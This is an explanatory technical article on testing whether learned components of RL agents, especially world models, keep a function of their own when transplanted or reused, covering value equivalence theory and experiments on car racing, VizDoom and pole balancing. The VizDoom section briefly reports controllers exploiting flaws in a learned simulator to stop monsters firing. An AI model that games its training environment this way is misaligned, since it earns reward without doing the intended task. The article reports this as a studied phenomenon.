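# Transplant and reuse tests for whether a learned component has a function of its own

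## Learned components and how they are tested apart from their system

Neural networks that control an agent often consist of parts named for their intended jobs, such as an encoder, a memory, a world model or a controller. It is hard to tell whether a part does its intended job after end-to-end training, because this training adjusts all the parts together to improve a single overall score. In transplant and reuse tests, an experimenter investigates this by removing one part (a component), freezing its weights, and using it with a new policy, a new reward or a network from another training run.

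Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, illustrate the difficulty with an agent that plays a two-dimensional car-racing game. At each time step, its encoder compresses a 64-by-64-pixel colour image into 32 numbers. Those numbers and the agent's previous action go into a recurrent network, the agent's "memory", which carries an internal vector of 256 numbers from one step to the next and is intended to predict the next 32 numbers. A controller, a single linear layer with 867 parameters, turns the encoder's output and the memory's internal vector into steering, acceleration and braking. Risi and Stanley trained all three components with a genetic algorithm. They kept a population of 200 agents, added random noise to the weights, and selected agents for the next generation by driving score alone. The best agent averaged 903 points over 100 random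 tracks, with a standard deviation of 72. The game counts as solved at 900.

The design came from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained the parts one at a time. The encoder learned to compress frames so that a decoder could reconstruct them, and the memory learned to predict the next code. Both learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving without reward information, which only the controller received. That agent scored 906, with a standard deviation of 21. The word "predictive" describes what this agent's memory was trained to do, but the evolved agent had no prediction target.

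The evolved agent's score also cannot replace a separate test of a component. The score depends on the whole mapping from images to actions, and the three parts could divide the work in many ways and still produce the same mapping. The controller receives the memory's internal vector and never the predicted code, so selection for driving does not favour accuracy in the layer that would output a prediction. Risi and Stanley found that the memory's activity strayed further from its average near corners than on straight road, and they took this as a sign that the agent relies on prediction there. But a network that only reacted to its input could show the same pattern, because corners also change the images and actions that feed into the memory.

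A reproduction of the original agent gives more direct grounds for doubt. In *Reproducing "World Models"*, Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan (2018) trained the encoder and the controller but left the memory at its random initial weights. The agent scored 870, against 860 for their version with a trained memory, with a spread of 120 points in both cases. The memory does contribute something, since Ha and Schmidhuber averaged only 632 with the encoder alone and 788 after giving the controller an extra layer, but on this game that contribution need not be prediction. Tallec and colleagues suggest that a single frame does not show how fast the car is moving, while even an untrained recurrent network retains enough of the earlier frames for a controller to use. But when Risi and Stanley left both the encoder and the memory random and evolved only the controller, the agent did not learn to drive. In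 *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) describe how, in the even simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, a controller fitted to an almost arbitrarily wrong model can still balance the real pole.

### States, rewards, values and models

The vocabulary used here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. For example, the agent might be a robot in a room of five by five floor tiles, with a charging dock on one of them. The *state* is the tile the robot is on. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring tile. The *reward* is 1 when the robot reaches the dock, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose actions, such as "go east until the wall, then north". *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which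 the state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

A *value function* gives, for each state, the sum of future rewards to expect under a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a tile three moves from the dock has value 0.9² = 0.81 if the robot drives straight there. If the policy is to drive in circles, the same tile has value 0. An action-value function, written Q(s, a), gives the corresponding sum for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

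A real robot receives camera images rather than the number of its tile. An encoder turns these images into a *latent state*, an internal vector that represents the current situation. A *dynamics model* is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For example, given the latent state for one tile and the action "east", it should return the latent state for the tile to the east. The encoder and dynamics model together make up a *world model*. An agent can simulate a sequence of moves by feeding the dynamics model its own predictions, and can plan by comparing several such sequences. Oh notes that researchers use "world model" inconsistently, sometimes for an explicit model like this and sometimes for predictive regularities spread through a network with no separate dynamics function. The tests described here need a component that can be removed, so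 they apply to explicit models.

If the dock moves to the opposite corner, the reward changes, and so do the value of nearly every tile and the best policy. But a step east from a given tile still leads to the same place. An accurate dynamics model could therefore still be used after everything built on it had changed, which is why reuse is worth testing.

### What counts as a function of its own

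A component has a *standalone function* if it keeps an input-output role when an experimenter replaces the parts that use its output. If the robot gets a new controller and its dynamics model still maps "this tile, east" to the next tile, the dynamics model has such a function. Whether a component has a standalone function depends on the replacements and inputs tested, and it can have one in part. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, similarly treat a module as a subnetwork that implements a reusable function. They searched ordinary networks for such subnetworks by learning which weights each function needs, and reported that common networks fail to reuse them. In this field, a designer sets the components' boundaries beforehand, which makes the components easier to extract but does not guarantee that each function lies within its component's boundary.

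Three claims about a component are easy to confuse: that it carries useful information, that it computes the function described by its label, and that any suitable user can read its output.

Carrying information is the weakest of these. To examine their evolved encoder, Risi and Stanley froze it and trained a new decoder to reconstruct images from its 32 numbers. The decoder could reproduce different stretches of road, which it could not do from a random encoder. The evolved code therefore retains information about the road, although, as they point out, this does not explain how the agent uses it. *Deep Innovation Protection* (Risi and Stanley, 2020) later tested the same type of agent in a first-person game in which it dodges fireballs. When they plotted the memory's internal vectors in two dimensions, situations that call for a move left separated from those that call for a move right.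 The encoder's output alone did not separate them. So the memory's vector is enough to choose the action. This may be because it contains a forecast of where the fireball will land, or because the memory has already done most of the processing the controller would otherwise do.

The clearest evidence on whether a component computes the function on its label comes from vision and language. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) studied networks that judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. The network for "all the dogs are black" chains small modules: "find" should mark every dog, "filter" should keep the black ones, "count" should return the number of dogs in each of the two sets, and "equal" should check that the two counts match. Training rewarded only the final true-or-false answer. The most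 flexible version answered 71.2% of cases correctly, close to the 71.7% of a comparable network without modules. But agreement between the regions the modules marked and those human annotators marked was only 0.11, on a scale where the image-processing stage allowed at most 0.89.

The cause was that some modules did work meant for others. The flexible "count" module had access to the visual features and could find and filter objects itself, so training put little pressure on the modules below it to do either. Replacing it with a bare sum, which has no parameters to learn, raised agreement to 0.28 and lowered accuracy to 68.4%. A version with a less flexible counter, separate training for "find" and "filter", and inputs stripped of the surrounding words reached an agreement of 0.47 and an accuracy of 68.7%. A module's input can also include the results of work meant for another module. One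 "find" module that should have marked the llamas in a picture marked none, apparently because its representation of the word had picked up "eating" from the rest of the sentence, and no llama in the picture was eating.

Subramanian and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether modules that match their labels cope better with new combinations. On photographs, the network whose modules matched their labels worst tended to generalise best to new sentence structures. On questions about written passages, supervising the modules directly raised the score on unseen operations from 32.3 to 78.3. At least in these systems, how well a module's output matches its label is thus a poor guide to its usefulness in a new setting, so the two should be tested separately.

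A learned component's output must also be usable by components it was not trained with. A dynamics model may predict every move of the robot correctly and still be useless to a controller from another robot if the two networks use incompatible latent coordinates. Joint training encourages this incompatibility through co-adaptation, in which parts adjust to each other so that each works with the other but not with a substitute. Risi and Stanley met this problem in the fireball game, where their original genetic algorithm failed. They hypothesized that an improvement in the encoder or memory at first hurts the agent because the controller still fits the old signals. They therefore relaxed selection on agents whose encoder or memory had recently changed, to give the controller time to readapt. The agents then survived for 824 time steps on average, above the 750 that count as a solution. Protecting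 agents after changes to the controller worked less well, and in the racing game the protection made no noticeable difference. These results suggest that how tightly parts depend on each other varies with the task, but the evidence is indirect because nobody exchanged parts between separately evolved agents.

### The tests

The idea behind the reuse tests began as a conjecture about people in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). They discuss Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, and ask the reader to imagine playing it with other goals, which are to get the lowest possible score, catch as many fish as possible, or touch every floe exactly once. The ice moves as before and only the reward differs. They conjecture that a competent player could switch goals with little or no further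 learning, and they find it hard to see how unless the player plans with an environment model that can be "modularly combined with arbitrary new reward functions". They contrast this with a deep Q-network, which learns action values for the game's own score and has no separate dynamics model to keep when the goal changes.

This argument rests on the lack of a rival explanation rather than on an experiment, and Lake and colleagues add that practised skills turn into habits and lose some of this flexibility. The same idea is now a standard argument for learned models in artificial agents. Oh describes a world model as something an agent learns once and then reuses across tasks by redefining goals or rewards. Researchers can test in several ways whether a particular learned model allows this.

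| Test | What stays frozen | What the experimenter replaces | What may be retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | Encoder and dynamics model | The policy | The new policy, on experience that the model generates |
| New reward | Dynamics model, usually with its encoder | The reward function | A policy or value function for the new reward; nothing if the agent plans directly |
| New goal | Encoder and dynamics model | The target state given to the planner | Usually nothing |
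| New partner network | The component and its new partner | The network that used the component's output | Nothing |
| New partner with an adapter | The component and its new partner | The old partner and the direct connection | Only the adapter |

In a *reuse test*, the component stays the same but gets a new task or user, such as a new policy, reward or goal. A *transplant test* moves the component into a separately trained network. An adapter, or *stitching layer*, is a small trained network that converts one network's internal vectors into input for another. A test is *zero-shot* if nothing may be retrained.

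Ha and Schmidhuber ran the new-policy test on a world model for the fireball game by training a controller entirely on experience that the model generated, then moving it into the real game. Risi and Stanley name the same test as an important next step for their evolved racing agent. An experimenter would probably have to train a new output layer first, because evolution for driving score never shaped the layer that outputs predictions. A good result would then be partly due to the new layer.

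The same uncertainty applies to every row of the table. A new policy can succeed because the task can be done even with large errors in the model, or because something trained after the swap made up for what the component lacked. A failure may mean that the component has no function outside its old system. It may also come from mismatched latent coordinates, inputs unlike the training data, or a model that is value equivalent to the real environment (it gives the same value updates) for other policies but not for the new one.

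## What training for reward or value requires a model to get right

An agent can score well with a model that is wrong about its environment. How wrong the model may be depends on how training uses it. Risi and Stanley's racing agent was selected by driving score, which requires only that the whole agent steer well. An agent that plans with a learned model needs more from its model, because it computes values from the model's predictions and uses those values to choose actions. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out what a model must get right for the values to be correct.

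They reasoned that a network too small to represent its whole environment should represent the parts that matter for planning. In small grid and pole-balancing tasks, they compared models trained to give correct values with models of the same size trained to predict the next state. The value-trained models led to better policies, especially when very small.

### Value equivalence

The definition relies on the *Bellman update*, which revises an estimate of a value function by looking one move ahead. Let v be any function that gives each state a number. For a policy π, the updated number for state s is

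(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)],

where A is the action that π chooses in s, and S′ is the state that follows. In words, the update adds the average immediate reward to the discounted average of v over the possible next states. Suppose v already gives 0.9 to a tile two moves from the robot's charging dock. If the robot drives straight to the dock, the update gives the tile one move further away 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Repeated updates from any starting function converge to the policy's true value function.

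Grimm and colleagues use "model" for a reward function together with transition probabilities. Such a model has its own Bellman update, written T̃_π. It is *value equivalent* to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

The model must therefore produce the right number in every state, for each policy and function in the two sets, but it doesn't have to predict the right next state.

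In an invented example, an action leads to state s1 or state s2 with equal chance, and v gives these states the values 2 and 4. A model always predicts a different state, s3, whose value is 3. If the immediate reward is r, the true update is r + γ(½ × 2 + ½ × 4) = r + 3γ, and the model's update is the same. The model is wrong about every transition, but a planner that uses only this v gets the same result from the model as from the environment.

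Suppose a new reward changes the values of s1, s2 and s3 to 0, 10 and 1. The true average over the next states is 5, but the model gives 1. A planner using the model would reject this action for an alternative worth 3, even though this action is better. The model gives the right update only when the value of s3 equals the average of the other two, as it would if the new values were 0, 10 and 5.

### How more policies and functions narrow the choice of model

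Adding policies to Π or functions to 𝒱 can rule out models but cannot admit new ones. In the illustration, each model divides the probability among s1, s2 and s3. With the first set of values, the average must be 3, which is true of every model that gives s1 and s2 the same probability p and s3 the remaining 1 − 2p. The model with p = 0 always predicts s3, and the model with p = ½ is correct. Adding the second set of values, for which the average must be 5, leaves only p = ½.

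Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model is value-equivalent for all policies and all functions. If the available models don't include the true one, for example because the network is too small to represent it, none of them qualifies.

A model can cover every function without being trained on each one. If its reward function is correct and it gives the right updates for two functions, it also gives them for any weighted sum of the two. Policies combine in a similar way, with weights that can differ between states. If the number of actions is finite, every policy can be covered by training on one policy per action, such as "always go east" and "always go north".

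For finite environments with a known reward, Grimm and colleagues also bound the dimension of the set of transition models that remain. With k linearly independent functions and m policies, none of which can be built from the others state by state, this set has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. In a room with 25 tiles and four moves, an unrestricted model has 24 × 25 × 4 = 2,400 free numbers. Four policies leave at most 1,500 with ten functions and none with 25. One policy with 25 functions may leave as many as 1,875, since a single policy gives no information about moves it never makes.

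The condition that the reward is known matters for reuse, because if a model also learns its reward, errors in the reward and in the transitions can cancel. For example, a model that always predicts s1, which has value 2, and overstates the immediate reward by γ also gives r + 3γ. When an experimenter replaces the reward function, only the transition error remains.

### Proper value equivalence

A planner does not need correct updates for every possible function. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), the requirement is agreement after k updates, with k growing without limit. Since all starting functions converge to the policy's value function, the set 𝒱 drops out of the definition. A model is *proper value equivalent* for Π if

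ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value function of π inside the model.

Several wrong models can meet this condition even when Π contains every policy. If the robot's room has a lamp that changes colour without affecting reward, the model can predict any sequence of colours without changing a single value. Its predictions of movement can be wrong too. Grimm and colleagues trained models to be proper value equivalent for all policies in a small maze called Four Rooms, then followed the maze's optimal policy inside one of them. The path included many diagonal moves, which the real maze forbids, but the errors cancelled out in the values.

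The guarantee of optimal planning requires Π to contain all *deterministic* policies, those that fix one action for each state. A policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment, because some deterministic policy is always optimal and the model gives every deterministic policy its true value. Leaving out one policy can break the guarantee, because if it is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and lead the planner to choose a worse one.

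This condition is demanding because the room with 25 tiles and four moves has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, about a million billion. Grimm and colleagues analysed the training of MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model in board games and Atari games. Using a simplified version of MuZero's training loss and an assumption about the smoothness of value errors, they showed that the loss limits the proper value equivalence error for one policy, the behaviour policy. The bound weights states by how often that policy visits them. In 2020 they had conjectured that MuZero's training might cover enough policies and functions for planning in complex environments, but their later derivation does not establish this.

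### Predictions for the reuse tests

The theory guarantees success on a reuse test only if the model gives correct results for every policy and function the new task introduces. For changes of reward and goal, we assume that the experimenter supplies a correct new reward function and that the old one was also correct, so only the transitions can be wrong.

**New policy.** A model that is proper value equivalent for the training policies gives correct values when one of them runs inside it. A new policy can fall outside this set even if the reward stays the same. In the illustration, if a new policy acts better after reaching s2 and raises that state's value from 4 to 6, the true average becomes 4, but the model still gives 3. If s1, s2 and s3 instead led to fixed payouts, no later choice could change their values, and the model would still be correct.

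One-step value equivalence also covers a policy that combines the actions of several training policies, but only for functions in 𝒱. To find this policy's value, a planner must repeat the update, using each result as the next input, so the guarantee holds only if 𝒱 also covers these intermediate functions. Searching for the best policy inside the model is riskier than evaluating a given one, because the search may try many policies that the guarantee doesn't cover and will favour those that the model overvalues.

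If the reward changes, the transitions remain adequate as long as the values under the new reward are weighted sums of functions in 𝒱. Doubling every reward is safe because it doubles every value. Adding together two rewards used in training is also safe for a policy whose values under both rewards are in 𝒱, but the best policy for the combined reward may be one that training never covered. Proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies covers a change to any other deterministic policy under the old reward. It does not cover every policy that chooses at random, since Grimm and colleagues give an example in which such a policy has a different value in the model. It also does not cover a reward that depends on features the old one ignored, such as a reward for turning the lamp green when the lamp did not matter before.

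A new goal can be written as a reward of 1 for reaching a target state and 0 otherwise. If the target is s1, the action in the illustration reaches it half the time, but the model predicts a probability of 0. If the target is s3, the action never reaches it, but the model predicts a probability of 1.

Being correct for every goal of reaching a target state is a much stronger requirement than being correct for one reward. If a function is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, its average over the next states is the probability of reaching the target in one step. A model that gets this average right for every target, state and action must therefore have every transition probability right. A model trained on a few goals doesn't need to get them all right, although it may still work for other goals whose values are close to those it has learned.

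### What competence at many goals implies

Recent theoretical work derives what an agent's policy must contain from how well the agent performs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see the full state and can reach any state from any other. Its policy is deterministic and takes as input a goal made up of at most n subgoals in sequence. On every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

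Under these assumptions, anyone with access to the policy can estimate the transition probabilities from its choices alone. To estimate the probability P that action a in state s leads to s′, they give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. One succeeds if at most k of a fixed number of attempts lead to s′, and the other succeeds if more than k do. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. As k increases, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first, and the switching point reveals P approximately. The error is at most

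√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. For the action in the illustration, the estimated chance of reaching s1 would lie between 0.39 and 0.61. A model that always predicts s3 would put this chance at 0. The bound is weaker for rare transitions, where a small absolute error can be large compared with the true probability.

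Richens and colleagues also show that agents whose goals concern only the next state don't need to know the transition probabilities. Such an agent's policy can be optimal and still give no information about them. This is consistent with the earlier result for one-step goals, which required the correct probability of success, because an optimal policy only has to choose the correct action.

Tests of the method used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell at roughly the theorem's rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work in small environments.

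Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows policies that choose at random, provided that δ is below ½. At ½, an agent could toss a coin between the two goals and reveal nothing. The result also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when all states look the same, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. After its first action, an optimal agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes notes that the conclusion fails if goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and may fail if slow success counts for less.

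*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case requirement with a limit on the average shortfall over a set of test tasks. The resulting guarantee depends on those tasks, because an agent need not make distinctions that its goals never test. It also depends on how the tasks are posed. When part of the state is hidden, an agent may only have to bet on whether an event is more likely than not, so the same bet can be right in two environments where the event's probability is 0.6 and 0.9. The probability can be recovered if the agent must compare the event with lotteries of known odds.

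Other work derives models that cover only part of the environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) does this for single transitions. Because general agents do not perform equally well on all tasks, it defines a separate set of goals for each transition. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) shows that if an agent achieves a set of intended outcomes, its policy encodes a model of the actions that serve those outcomes. Both papers suggest that a reused model may support new tasks that depend on familiar transitions but fail on tasks that need others.

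None of these theorems shows where in the network the model is. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the policy of the whole agent and do not claim that the agent uses it for planning. The necessary information could be spread across the encoder, memory and controller, even if one component is labelled "world model". An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem while its dynamics model fails a reuse test.

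Nayebi's results are also relevant to transplant tests. If two agents perform almost perfectly on the same tests, and their memories keep only the distinctions those tests require, then both memories must carry the same distinctions. However, they may encode these distinctions in incompatible latent coordinates, and the theorem does not imply that a small adapter could learn to translate between them.

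### Why trained networks can depart from these predictions

Value equivalence is an ideal that allows a model to have errors but does not require them. A model trained on one reward may still learn the true transitions, perhaps because they are the easiest solution for its network to represent, so success on a new reward does not contradict the theory. But failure on a policy and reward used in training shows that the model has not reached the ideal.

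One cause of such failures is the training loss. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, studied losses like MuZero's, which compare the value of a predicted state with a value target from real experience. If the model makes random predictions, the simplest of these losses penalises variation in the predicted values even when their average is correct.

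In the illustration, the true model predicts s1 or s2 at random. Half the time its prediction differs from the state that follows, which gives a squared error of (4 − 2)² = 4, so its average loss is 2. The model that always predicts s3 has an average loss of 1. Both models are value equivalent in this case. If the value of s3 were 3.5, always predicting s3 would give the wrong value, but the average loss would be 1.25, still lower than the true model's. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of the variance in the model's predicted values. In simulated control tasks, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training for a humanoid but made less difference for a dog.

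Most models of this type always make a single prediction, so they do not have this problem. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can give correct expected values even in a random environment, if the states form a connected space and the relevant functions are continuous. For example, if some states are worth 2 and others 4, some state must be worth 3, and the model can predict that state. The proof does not show that training will find such a model.

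Many agents also learn more than value requires, because their designers add a second loss for predicting the next latent state. If the model makes a single prediction, this loss pushes it toward the average of the latent vectors for s1 and s2. That average has the correct value only if value is a linear function of the latent vector plus a constant. The extra loss can conflict with value equivalence, but it can also preserve information needed for a later reward.

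The theory of value equivalence takes the states as given, so it leaves out a further limit set by the encoder. An encoder trained together with the model may discard the lamp's colour if the colour has no effect on value. A new policy or planner could not then recover the colour from the latent state, even if the dynamics model predicted every latent transition correctly.

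## Training a new policy inside a frozen world model

A world model that gives correct values for the policies used in its training may give wrong values for a new one. To test for this, an experimenter freezes the encoder and dynamics model, trains a new policy from scratch on simulated experience only, and runs it in the real environment without further training.

Besides the model, the simulation needs starting states, a reward and a rule for ending an episode. If these come from the real environment or another trained network, the new policy is getting help from outside the frozen model.

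### Learning to dodge simulated fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber did this in 2018 with the fireball game, which runs on VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They trained the encoder and memory on random play, much as they had for car racing, but also trained the memory to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame. This prediction determined when a simulated episode ended, and therefore the agent's total reward. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to find a linear controller with 1,088 parameters that survived as long as possible in the simulation.

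In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of their paper, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) report that the best controller survived an average of 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game. A random policy lasted 210 steps, and the best entry on the public leaderboard lasted 820.

The real game was easier because they had deliberately made the simulation harder. Their memory model outputs a probability distribution over the next latent code, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how random each sample is. At higher temperatures the fireballs move less predictably, and the agent sometimes dies for no apparent reason. The scores below are averages with standard deviations.

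| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulation | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost any policy then gets a perfect score, so the controller has no reason to learn to dodge. In early experiments, some controllers exploited a subtler flaw by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made a forming fireball disappear. *World Models* gives two reasons why such flaws are easy to exploit. The controller receives the memory's internal vector, which is like seeing the internal state of the game engine, and its search can lead to situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Raising the temperature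 adds randomness, which makes these tricks unreliable.

The same frozen weights therefore led to a real score of 193 or 1,092, depending on the sampling temperature. The simulated score can't be used to choose the temperature, because it falls steadily as the temperature rises, while the real score peaks at 1.15. Although no controller trained in the real game, the experimenters had to test controllers there to find the best temperature.

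### Observational dropout

Ha and Schmidhuber's memory had learned to predict, so its success as a simulator says little about models that come out of end-to-end training. Freeman and colleagues ran the test on models that had never had a prediction target. They trained a policy and a model together with a method they call *observational dropout*, which withholds most of the real observations and makes the agent rely on the model's output instead. If oₜ is the real observation at time t and õₜ is what the policy receives, then

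õₜ₊₁ = oₜ₊₁ with probability p, and M(õₜ, aₜ) with probability 1 − p,

where M is the model, aₜ is the action and p is the *peek probability*. Between peeks, the model works from its own previous outputs. The policy gets no signal telling it which observations are real. Meanwhile the real environment keeps running, and the reward depends only on its true state.

The training algorithm tries many randomly altered sets of weights and moves both networks toward those that earn more reward. A wrong prediction lowers the reward only if it leads the policy to act badly. When p is 1, the policy never uses the model, so the reward cannot affect how the model is trained. Lowering p makes the reward depend more on the model, but the agent then observes its environment less often.

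A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, objected that a policy able to tell real observations from generated ones would not need forward predictions and could instead use the model as the memory of an ordinary recurrent network. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they usually kept the policy too small to do this. In the pole and racing experiments, the policy had only ten hidden units.

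### Swinging up a pole

In the first experiment, the agent pushes a cart back and forth to swing up a pole and balance it near the centre of the track. No linear policy can do this, because the agent must first add energy to the pole and then remove it near the top. The jointly trained agents still solved the task most of the time when they received one real observation in ten, and about half the time when they received one in twenty.

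Freeman and colleagues then trained a new policy from scratch inside each model and ran it with the real cart and pole. They repeated the experiment ten times for each peek probability. Peek probabilities of about 3% to 5% produced models that could train useful policies. The better policies swung the pole up and balanced it briefly, which corresponds to a score above about 300. The original agents needed about 500 to count as reliable. The worse policies spun the pole continuously or drove the cart off the screen.

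Models trained with frequent peeks were poor simulators because their agents could solve the task without using the models. The original agent could therefore score well even if its model did not work as a simulator on its own. The useful models came from agents that had few peeks and had to rely on their models.

The useful models also tend to be inaccurate where the original agents didn't need accuracy. In one model, trained with a peek probability of 5%, the pole comes to rest at a slight tilt. A policy trained in this model swings the real pole up and balances it for a while before it falls. In other models, even the best policy can balance the simulated pole only briefly. Freeman and colleagues explain that balancing is easy with an occasional look at the real pole, so the original policy didn't need accurate predictions for it. Swinging the pole up was harder, and the model learned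 that part. A new policy has to learn both swinging up and balancing from the model, because it gets no real observations during training.

They also compared these models with models trained explicitly to predict the next observation. The predictive models were trained on data collected while an agent learned the task without a model, from its first attempts until it succeeded. When both kinds of model had 120 hidden units, reward training could produce the better simulator, but this advantage disappeared when the predictive model was ten times wider. This is consistent with Grimm and colleagues' finding that training for value helps most when a model is very small.

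But the comparison doesn't isolate the training objective, because the two kinds of model also learned from different experience. The models' sizes are uncertain too, since the paper's appendix gives the reward-trained model 30 hidden units instead of 120. Freeman and colleagues added the comparison in response to the NeurIPS reviews. One reviewer welcomed it but still saw no clear reason to prefer their method to explicit prediction.

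### Apples, fires and racing cars

In the second experiment, an agent moves around a 12-by-12 grid with 30 apples and 30 fires. It gains 6 points for an apple and loses 8 for a fire. It receives only a 5-by-5 window of the grid, and neither the policy nor the model has any memory. When the agent moves right, everything in the window shifts one column to the left, so most of the next window is simple to predict and only the new column on the right is uncertain.

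Freeman and colleagues compared the output of each of these models with the true next observation over 1,000 random moves in each direction, but did not train new policies in the models. One type of model had 1,201 parameters and was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small rule at every position. A typical example, trained with a peek probability of 75%, predicted the shift reliably only for moves down and to the right, which was enough for the agent to do its task.

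The other type was fully connected, with 10,650 parameters, and could in principle have represented the shifts more accurately. Its outputs had no readable relation to the next observation, yet its agents scored almost as well as the convolutional ones. Freeman and colleagues describe the convolutional agents as reliably better, but a NeurIPS reviewer saw no significant difference in the submitted results. Freeman and colleagues compare the fully connected model's output to the internal vector of a recurrent network, which a policy can learn to use even if nobody can interpret it. A new policy trained inside either model would learn from false transitions, although some directions would still be correct in the convolutional model.

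The third experiment used the car-racing game. A separately trained encoder reduced each image to 16 numbers, and a model with ten hidden units produced the change from one set of numbers to the next. Agents that missed 70% of the real frames could still get around the track, with occasional mistakes. Freeman and colleagues decoded the model's outputs into images and saw small movements of the car relative to the road and upcoming bends. One of the bends was not on the track, and it disappeared only when the next real frame arrived. The model also tended to omit the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view.

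They then froze the racing model and trained a new linear policy with only the model's ten hidden units as input, running this five times for each peek probability. The average score was highest for models trained with a peek probability of about 40%. Models trained with fewer peeks were more likely to yield a policy that scored 800, which means driving with only occasional errors. The best result was slightly below the best published scores for the game.

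This test reuses the model as a source of features instead of as a simulator. An untrained model can also supply useful features, as the memory that Tallec and colleagues used on this game did. Freeman and colleagues' experiment partly controls for this. When the agent can peek often, training hardly shapes the model, and the average score was lower for those models, so training does seem to have improved the features.

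### How a wrong model can produce a working controller

Freeman and colleagues show how little a model may need to get right, using the easier task of balancing a pole that starts almost upright. A linear equation describes the pole for small, slow movements on a heavy cart. They propose drawing a model's coefficients at random, finding a linear controller that stabilises this model, and using that controller on the real pole. They report that random search finds working combinations efficiently, even though the models are useless for prediction.

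An invented example shows why. Let x be the pole's tilt, x′ the speed at which the tilt changes, x″ its acceleration and u the controller's push:

x″ = ax + bu, with u = −k₁x − k₂x′.

The number a measures how strongly gravity pulls a tilted pole further over, b measures the effect of a push, and k₁ and k₂ set how hard the controller reacts to tilt and speed. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

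x″ + bk₂x′ + (bk₁ − a)x = 0.

This is the equation of a damped spring. The pole returns to upright if the damping and the spring force are both positive, which requires bk₂ > 0 and bk₁ > a.

Suppose the true values are a = 10 and b = 1, and that k₂ = 5 throughout. A model with a = 15 overestimates the pull of gravity by half. A controller with k₁ = 20 is stable both in this model and on the real pole, because 20 is greater than both 15 and 10. Another model, with a = 5, underestimates the pull by half. A controller with k₁ = 6 is stable in this model, but the real pole falls. The real pole's equation becomes x″ + 5x′ − 4x = 0, and a small tilt eventually doubles about once per unit of time.

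Every controller of this form that stabilises the model with a = 15 has k₁ above 15, so it will also stabilise the real pole. Training inside the model with a = 5 might produce k₁ = 20, which would work on the real pole, or it might produce k₁ = 6, which would fail, because strong pushes are penalised. Whether the policy transfers then depends on the training method as well as the model. Overestimating gravity is similar to raising the temperature in the fireball game, since both make the simulation harder than reality.

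If the model has the wrong sign for b, every controller that works in the model pushes the real pole over. A controller that works on the real pole is therefore good evidence that the model has the right direction for a push, but weak evidence that it has the right strength for gravity. Freeman and colleagues add that most tasks cannot be learned in such a wide range of models. Swinging the pole up is one of those tasks, so their success with it is more informative.

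### Catching a ball after training on predicted images

Transfer can also vary between models that predict about equally well. Nunley (2026), in *Neural Fields as World Models*, trained policies to catch a falling ball with a two-jointed arm. The "real" environment was a simple two-dimensional physics simulation. The world model learned to predict the next image from recordings of random arm movements. A second network, the catch predictor, learned to recognise from the model's images whether the arm had caught the ball. Nunley then froze both networks and trained a policy to maximise the predicted chance of a catch. Because both networks are differentiable, the training algorithm could calculate how a small change in each motor command would alter that chance.

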